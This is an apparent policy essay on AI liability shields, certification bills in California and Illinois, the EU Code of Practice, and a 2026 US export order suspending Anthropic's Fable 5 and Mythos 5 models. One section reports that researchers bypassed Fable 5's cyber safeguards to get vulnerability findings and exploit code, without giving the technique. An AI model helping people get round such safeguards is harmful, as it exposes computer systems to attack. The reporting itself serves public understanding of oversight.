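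Ball would have several private bodies compete, and he takes no position on which of their approaches is best. Under his plan, neither companies nor officials would directly set the threshold for protection from liability. He prefers this to a central regulator partly because he thinks many groups besides AI companies would try to capture such a regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby it to slow down products that threaten their work.

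He also doubts that governments would pay for the job. The agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips had bipartisan support but lacked money and used outdated computer systems. The poor state of the American testing centre in 2026 supports his prediction. Companies might also share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

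Ball accepts that developers should bear a meaningful share of the costs their models impose on others. If an AI system can commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he argues, it would be unjust to leave the whole response to the police and taxpayers. His plan would pressure developers through the private bodies' standards instead of lawsuits. If those standards were weak, certified developers would face little pressure from either.

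### The objections

In the worked example, the company with full immunity stopped at the official minimum even though more safety was worth the money. In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee made this objection to a bill that offered immunity, warning of a "check-the-box" approach. Under the bill, a certified developer would have had little economic reason to look for new dangers or do more than its certificate required.

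A safe harbour also gives companies more reason to lobby. Suppose officials are choosing between thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent in the example. A company with full immunity saves $60 million if they choose 1 per cent, while a company that is fully liable and can pay damages saves nothing, because it would buy the extra safeguards anyway. Using private certifiers doesn't remove this pressure, since a certifier that depends on developers for business may relax its standards to attract them. Ball's plan includes measures to prevent this, but they would have to overcome the certifiers' interest in keeping their clients.

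Thresholds can become outdated too. New attack methods may make safeguards inadequate soon after an official approves them, and a company with immunity would have less reason to replace them. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making certificates expire quickly and letting officials revoke them, provided that someone notices in time that the safeguards are no longer adequate.

In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) point to Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what users post. They credit the immunity with helping to create the modern internet, but also blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and damage children's mental health. Thirty years later, some American courts have begun to get around it by treating addictive designs as defective products. Section 230 shows how long a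 legal protection can last after lawmakers' understanding of a technology has gone out of date, though the comparison isn't exact, because platforms did not have to meet a safety threshold to get immunity.

These objections are strongest against full immunity. If compliance is only evidence of care, a jury can hear that the threshold was old, that the company lobbied for it, or that the company knew about a danger the threshold did not cover. The company would have less certainty than under full immunity, but that seems reasonable while nobody has shown that they can set a good threshold for severe AI risks.

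### How California's bill lost its liability shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 gave companies that complied nearly full immunity, but the final version treated compliance only as evidence. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers it would create. Ball states in his paper that the views are his own.

Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have chosen private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the defendant could have avoided liability by showing that the product was certified at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

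The bill's liability shield covered businesses that used a certified product as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The certifier would at worst have lost its official status under the bill.

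Officials would have had limited control over the standard for this immunity. Each certifier would have proposed its own plan, and the Attorney General would have had to decide whether it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but could not have modified it. The certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the AI industry. This version would have let a private body define acceptable risk and prevented injured people from challenging that definition in court.

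Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill, and so did the industry groups it would have protected. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and, like the trade association TechNet, it wanted more industry participation. Supporters included academics and civil society experts, who argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a traditional agency.

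The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Under the version of 1 May 2025, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That version no longer protected businesses that only used the product. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it.

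CalMatters' *SB 813*, a record of the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers later removed the presumption as well and proposed replacing the Attorney General's role with a state commission. By June 2026, the commission was to write official safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the more demanding standards had to include criteria for judging whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given the "severity and likelihood of potential harms". This could have produced something close to an official risk threshold, although companies would have been free to ignore it.

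The commission was also removed from the bill. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. In the version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for choosing private "independent verification organisations", which propose their own benchmarks and methods. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the bill gave few objective minimum qualifications for these organisations.

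Only a rule about evidence survived from the liability protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can show the court its audit, but the court can still find that it was careless.

This differs little from the ordinary rule. The Consumer Attorneys of California told legislators in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The new wording should at least make it harder to keep an audit out of court. But it refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to a favourable result, so victims might use a critical audit against the company that commissioned it. That could discourage companies from hiring a verifier, which the law does not require.

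The law also specifies that it does not create liability solely because a company failed to meet one of its standards. When a company breaks a safety regulation, victims can often argue that the violation itself proves carelessness, and this provision blocks that argument. Neither meeting nor missing a standard is enough to prove whether a company was careful.

### Protection for publishing a plan

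A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given companies far more protection while requiring less of them. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, a developer would not have been responsible for a catastrophe if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published detailed safety and transparency plans. Such catastrophes included those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed $1 billion of property.

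A company could therefore have written a weak threshold, published it, and been protected from claims of ordinary negligence. The exception for recklessness would have left victims some recourse in extreme cases, but a company that failed to buy a worthwhile safeguard, as in the worked example, might be careless without being reckless.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. In a statement to CBS News, the company emphasised consistent state safety rules, with penalties similar to those in California and New York. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported another that would have required independent audits. The Illinois legislature passed a different bill that spring, SB 315, with both companies' support. It requires yearly outside audits.

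### Reliance on the European Code

In the EU, meeting an approved standard mainly protects a developer from enforcement by regulators. Until official technical standards are available, Article 55 of the AI Act allows the developer of a model with systemic risk to rely on an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. Once those standards are available, a developer that complies with them will be presumed to have met the duties they cover, a presumption the Act does not grant for following the code.

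Signing the Code may also help a developer that has already broken the rules. A fine can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account any commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. Developers write their own acceptance criteria under the Code, so part of this protection depends on thresholds they chose, although the AI Office can reject a weak justification for them.

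None of this stops an injured person from suing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes two recent EU efforts to help people harmed by AI, who often struggle to get evidence. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted the second measure, a separate AI Liability Directive. The revised directive covers products placed on the market from December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a producer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. A producer has a defence if obeying the law caused the defect. A developer that followed the Code would struggle to use that defence, because the Code is voluntary and does not forbid extra safeguards.

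### Anthropic's position and the bills in Congress

In its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) proposes new federal duties for developers but says that complying with them should not itself bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also says federal law should leave state common-law claims, such as negligence, in place. A court could presumably still treat compliance as evidence that a developer took care.

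Anthropic turned down legal protection that it could have asked for, which is notable. The company may also have a commercial reason, because a company that already spends heavily on safety loses less from strict liability rules than a careless rival. In November, Baker Botts reported that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The June framework had allowed Congress to take over roughly these areas if the federal rules were strong enough. These areas do not include claims for damages.

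Other federal drafts would expand liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would bar companies from using contracts to waive these rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat proposed another draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers.

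Democrats won majorities in Congress the following month. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on the safety of frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress does set a federal threshold, the clause on state law may matter as much to victims as the threshold itself. A clause that preserves negligence claims would leave compliance as evidence in those lawsuits, while one that bars states from adding "requirements" could end them.

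## What if a government declares a model too dangerous after the fact?

Protection from lawsuits does little for a company if officials can take its model off the market anyway. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release, although no published rule defined when a model was too dangerous to sell. The order was a later declaration, meaning an official finding that a model is too dangerous, made after the developer has built or released it and without a threshold published beforehand.

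### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems.

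Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When government officials learned of this, they asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Amodei resisted, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

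On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

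On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models.

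Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, promising government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. In the meantime it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

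### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

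The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a digest of press reports, adds that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Some reports also described a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass, but The Next Web cautions that those reports rely on anonymous sources.

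Officials had reason to worry about what Mythos 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a bypass gave the public those abilities, even three days on the market was too long.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the bypass of the model's safeguards as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also warned that no developer can prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases.

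Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's argument is that Fable 5 added no marginal risk, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The argument is strong if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself. The company also reports that the federal testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though a statement from the centre would be better evidence.

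The government published neither the order nor evidence that could settle the disagreement. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

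Officials also did not say how much risk they would have accepted, or which test Fable 5 failed on 12 June and passed by 30 June. When Commerce lifted the order, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The new classifier may have satisfied officials, or they may have given more weight to the commitments or to the worry that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable.

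### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

By the end of June, OpenAI had also restricted a model because of the government's concerns. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

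This weakens the suspicion that the US government cared only about Anthropic's models. But a request can be harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, so it had no official decision to take to court. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might also reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse.

### What makes a later declaration arbitrary

Declaring a model too dangerous after its release can be arbitrary even if the government is right about the danger. Anthropic could not have checked Fable 5 against the government's limit before releasing it, because the government had not published one. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. A developer in that position can cooperate with official testers for weeks, as Anthropic says it did, and still not know whether it may keep selling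 its model.

The EU's AI Act is only slightly more specific. The Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to request safeguards, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can learn the technique. Officials could announce in advance the score at which they would intervene. But they should be wary of adopting the companies' version unchanged, since every company drafting it sells AI models or access to them.

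When a government has no set standard for calling a model too dangerous, failing to explain its decision makes the problem worse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Commerce could have published guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Officials had good reason to keep the details of the bypass secret, but they could have explained in general terms which abilities alarmed them without helping an attacker, and the company would have known what to fix.

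The government also appears to have treated similar models differently. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, several models that could do everything described in Amazon's report stayed on sale throughout June.

Anthropic had reason to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. That does not show that Commerce acted out of a grudge. Amazon's report was about Fable 5 rather than a competitor's model, and officials dropped the controls within three weeks. But a published explanation would have let outsiders compare Fable 5 with the models the government left alone and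 judge whether it was treated fairly.

### What a court could review

American law usually gives a company several ways to contest a decision like this. The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a rule they had no way of knowing. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. Agencies also need clear permission from Congress to make retroactive rules, as the Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988).

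Both principles would have protected Anthropic if Commerce had fined it for letting foreigners use Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. They offer much less protection against the order Commerce actually sent, which restricted future access and did not penalise the release. A company can still lose most of a new model's value this way.

The Administrative Procedure Act would have been more useful, because it lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious. In practice, the agency has to give reasons that fit the evidence and explain any difference in how it treats similar cases. For most new rules, it must also publish a proposal and consider comments before the rule takes effect.

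Export controls are largely exempt from these requirements. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the text published by GovInfo, removes the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The only two exceptions concern penalties, so a company that obeys an order has fewer rights than one that does not. Commerce would have had to offer Anthropic a hearing before fining it for ignoring the order, but Anthropic complied and so had no right to one.

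Congress kept this arrangement despite longstanding expert advice. In 1991, ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in the previous export law was unnecessary and recommended repealing it. ACUS found that the exemption had made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) likewise described exporters' opportunities for judicial review as extremely limited.

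The National Academies thought that general principles of administrative law might still allow courts to examine Commerce's actions in a few cases. A company can argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Anthropic made both kinds of argument when it sued over the Pentagon's label, according to Tech Policy Press, and also claimed that the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The export exemption would block only that last claim.

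An argument that Commerce exceeded its powers could well have succeeded. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce usually sends these letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The regulation it cited this time concerns military-intelligence users connected with specific countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

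It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the rules, a company "exports" technology inside the United States when it releases the technology or its source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In 2016 Commerce wrote that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover.

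Commerce could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review doubts this reply would work, because the rules do not treat handing over a program as a release of its source code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which its members evidently thought existing law did not cover.

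On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. An 18-day suspension can drive away a developer's customers and still end before a judge has decided whether it was legal.

### The risk of abuse

The Cato Institute argues that this kind of power invites abuse. The executive can declare a model unfit without applying a threshold or publishing its reasons, and expect the public to take its word. A company has no set criteria on which to base an appeal. Cato worries in particular that a president could use a claim of danger to punish a company whose model seemed "too woke" or spread views he disliked. Much of what people do with AI models is speech that the First Amendment protects, and a safety order with no stated reasons could hide an attempt to censor it.

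Cato also thinks the power affects companies even when officials don't use it. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A developer that hears this may agree to terms no law requires, and the public would then have no order to object to. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 may be an example, although nobody has shown that OpenAI acted out of fear.

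Companies can challenge such a decision in court by arguing that the executive exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, so Cato goes a little too far when it says they have no way to get the courts to scrutinise it. But a company that suspects censorship has to prove the government's motive, which is difficult when officials have given no reasons and can plausibly cite national security.

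The objection applies whoever is president. An administration could abuse the power by suspending a safe model because it disliked the company's politics, or by leaving a dangerous model alone because it wanted the company's support. Without a published threshold, voters would struggle to notice either abuse.

### The case for discretion

A government that could act only on published thresholds would be unable to respond to a danger nobody had predicted. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault that no category in its framework clearly covered. If a developer refused to hold back a model like that, officials might have to choose between acting without a threshold and doing nothing.

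Writing the missing rule could take far too long, because an attacker who learns of a serious bypass might use it within a few days. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed it, and California has given a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for choosing AI auditors.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues from an export lawyer's point of view that if officials believe foreigners can access dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious move is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. On this reading, the export system worked as designed when the June order was issued.

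An invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose that shutting a model down costs its developer and users $40 million a day. If a reported bypass is as dangerous as officials fear, leaving the model online will cause an average of $1 billion of damage a day. Officials should shut the model down if the expected damage exceeds the cost, which happens when the chance that the report is right is above:

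40 ÷ 1,000 = 4 per cent

On the first evening, officials might put that chance at 10 per cent. The expected damage is then $100 million a day, so they are right to act, although they are probably wrong about the danger. If three days of testing lower the chance to 2 per cent, the expected damage falls to $20 million a day, and they should restore the model. The mistake will have cost $120 million. If they wait 18 days, as Commerce did, it will cost $720 million.

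This supports a power to act quickly on weak evidence, but it also shows that the justification can disappear within days. Officials need to test the report at once and lift the order if the danger turns out to be small. Requiring them to give reasons and defend the order before a judge soon afterwards would not slow the original decision. Acting quickly is therefore compatible with most of what Cato wants.

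Acting fast can also interfere with fixing the model. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees' access to a model may keep out some of the researchers who could fix it. Commerce's order covered foreign employees, so even an official who was sure the model was dangerous would have had reason to write a narrower order.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would create such a process.

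Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill and reported on it on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report, the government could stop a model's release or use only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

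Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found one of these imminent risks would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce could not act alone. No other federal agency or officer could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

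This process would correct several faults of the June order. Developers would know in advance which dangers could lead to a suspension. Commerce would have to present its evidence to someone outside the executive branch, and the developer could presumably answer it. A judge might also ask why Commerce hadn't acted against similar models, although press accounts of the draft don't mention a duty to treat similar models the same way. Anthropic's June framework for regulating AI lists that duty as an option.

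Commerce would probably have struggled to get a suspension of Fable 5 under the draft. Cyberattacks are on the list, but a judge would have wanted evidence that the bypass created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack, and Anthropic would have presented tests showing that weaker models could do the same things. Because Anthropic wrote the bill and would probably have won under it, legislators have reason to examine the standard closely, though this doesn't prove the standard is wrong.

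The draft bill might not prevent another order like June's, depending on how it defines a suspension and whether it limits the Commerce Department's existing export powers. In June, the department required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 but did not formally suspend the model. Anthropic shut it down because it could not tell which users were foreign.

The draft also lacks a complete risk threshold. It specifies how severe the harm must be and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, but the reported wording gives no probability. A judge could demand a 50 per cent chance of a mass killing or accept 1 in 10,000. Congress would have moved the decision about acceptable risk from a government department to a court without making it itself.

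### Hard cases for the draft

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that the government could not block a model over a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage. Suppose one model has a 90 per cent chance of causing a $900 million cyberattack, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 billion one. The first model's expected damage is $810 million and the second's is $2 million. Only the second would meet the severity requirement, so a judge could not suspend the first but could suspend the second if its risk was foreseeable and imminent.

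Any fixed threshold produces cases like this near the boundary, but other remedies, such as lawsuits, still apply below it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so the company could survive a $900 million judgment, and the risk of one gives it a reason to be careful. Lawsuits work better as a remedy for property damage than for deaths. A model likely to kill 40 people would also stay on the market, and compensation would not bring them back. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) similarly objects to leaving smaller disasters out of the government's reach.

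The bill's requirement that a risk be imminent before a model can be suspended causes more trouble, particularly with biological weapons. Suppose a new model could guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, and the group would need a year of laboratory work. On the day of release, a judge might find that the risk is not imminent. Eleven months later the attack is imminent, but the group already has its instructions, so suspending the model would achieve little.

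A judge could avoid this result by asking whether the risk, rather than the attack, was imminent, since a release planned for tomorrow would start to endanger people tomorrow. The reported wording allows that reading but does not require it. The June framework handled the problem better. Under one of its options, an agency could seek restrictions whenever an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and an imminent risk was a reason to act faster. The draft, as press reports describe it, allows action only when the risk is imminent.

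The reported draft's list omits some severe dangers. It names biological weapons but not chemical ones, which could also kill more than 50 people and which Anthropic's own CB-1 threshold covers. California's SB 53, whose language the draft reportedly follows, also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mother Jones gives the example of AI-powered fraud, which could cost the public more than $1 billion without any cyberattack. The June framework also included the automation of AI research as a fourth category, because it could accelerate the other three.

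A short list makes abuse harder, since officials cannot pass off their dislike of a chatbot's opinions as a biological threat. But the draft would also bar any other agency from suspending a model. If a model proved able to help terrorists make nerve gas, Commerce would have no grounds to go to the judge, and nobody else in the federal government could halt the model. Congress would have to amend the law, or officials would have to find a way around it, as they arguably did with export controls in June.

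One possible remedy is in Anthropic's June framework, which suggests that an agency could impose temporary restrictions when catastrophic risk is imminent. The restrictions would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Congress could extend this emergency power to dangers outside the list, provided that officials gave the court their reasons. A president could still misuse the power, but only until the period ended. Press accounts of the October draft mention no temporary power, so a model might stay available until a judge ruled, even if the danger was on the list.

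The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, like Anthropic's draft, would give the government authority to halt dangerous models, and that a bipartisan group of senators has drafted its own bill on catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In early November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft. That same month, Amodei proposed giving regulators the power to block training, which goes further than his company's draft.

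## What should the public be told about a threshold?

Often, the public can read which abilities a company tests for but not how much danger it has decided to accept, although the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. Officials create a similar problem when they suspend a model without giving reasons, because its developer can only guess what would satisfy them.

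An explanation of a company's choice of threshold lets other people disagree with it. If a company writes that it will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, a voter can object that this is too high and a legislator can propose a lower figure. A promise to keep the risk "acceptable" gives them no figure to dispute. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company's choice of safeguards still implies a tolerance, but most outsiders cannot work out what it is.

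Outsiders also need an explanation of each threshold to compare companies and notice changes. Two companies may both promise to guard against "significant" help with a weapon but mean very different things by "significant". When a company rewrites its threshold, readers cannot tell whether it now tolerates more risk unless they know how much it tolerated before. A precise explanation is also easier to enforce than a promise to act "appropriately".

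### What a full explanation contains

A reader should be able to find the answers to six questions:

1. What harm does the threshold guard against, and how severe is it?
2. How likely may that harm be, over what period, and does the limit apply to one model or to all of the company's models?
3. Why did the company choose that level instead of a higher or lower one?
4. What evidence connects that level of risk to the ability that evaluators test for?
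5. Whom did the company consult, and how did it respond to their objections?
6. What happens when a model reaches the threshold, and who decides that it has?

Campos and colleagues would accept a rough answer to the first question for now. A company could describe the harm in words, as a scenario, as long as it gave the probability as a number. Their example is a limit of 10 per cent on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would also have companies justify any large departure from the risks other industries tolerate, perhaps with a cost-benefit analysis. A limit of 10 per cent a year would need a lot of justification, and readers can see this because the limit is stated as a number.

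### One threshold, rewritten

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is one of the clearer ones. The version below answers all six questions. The plain text paraphrases OpenAI's 2025 framework. The text in italics is invented to fill in what the framework leaves out, and some of its figures come from the worked example at the start.

> OpenAI is concerned that a model could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, making terrorist attacks more likely. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured. *OpenAI will accept an added chance of such an attack of up to 1 in 10,000 per year from each model, and up to 1 in 2,000 from all its models together. It expects the models' medical benefits to save far more lives than would be lost to this added risk, and it has published the calculation.* A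 model reaches the threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. *"Meaningful" means that an attempt becomes at least three times as likely to succeed. This assumes 50 attempts a year, each with a 1 in a million chance of success without the model. OpenAI has published its reasons for both figures and the design of the study that tests for a tripling.* *It consulted security agencies, biologists and a random sample of the public. Most of the public sample wanted a lower limit, and OpenAI has published its reply to them.* OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group. They will not release a model that has reached the threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, *which means bringing the added chance back below 1 in 10,000 per year. They will also notify the authorities.* If another developer releases a comparable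 model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, and it will announce the change.

OpenAI supplied most of the description of the ability and of its own response. Nearly everything about the size of the risk is in italics, including the meaning of "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and whether a model passes depends on those two words.

Outside reviewers have asked OpenAI for some of the same additions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of nine developers, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one, and end its leaders' power to override the safety group.

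### What the law makes companies explain

California and the EU both require developers to describe their thresholds in writing, but they divide the information between the public and officials in nearly opposite ways. The table compares the European Commission's Code of Practice with SB 53, whose publication rules are in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025).

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
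|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the threshold | The developer describes its approach to setting thresholds | The developer justifies its acceptance criteria and how they keep risk acceptable |
| Reasons for releasing a model | A summary of the risk assessment and its results | A detailed justification, including safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Who sees these reasons | Anyone | The AI Office, while the public may get a summary |
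| What the developer may withhold from the public | Whatever it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Explaining what is missing | The developer describes and justifies each redaction, and keeps the full text for five years | No such duty for the public summary |

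Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification, but it does not have to justify its original threshold. It could report that its specialists chose the threshold after internal discussion and leave out what they discussed. A company that starts with a lax threshold therefore has less to explain than one that later relaxes a strict threshold.

The Code requires developers to give better reasons, but the public may never read them. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can skip the summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The AI Office gets a much fuller report, in which the developer must justify the release, describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, and include at least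 five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

Even the AI Office may not receive a number. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they can answer with a word such as "moderate". Two developers could both report a moderate risk when one meant a probability ten times as high as the other's.

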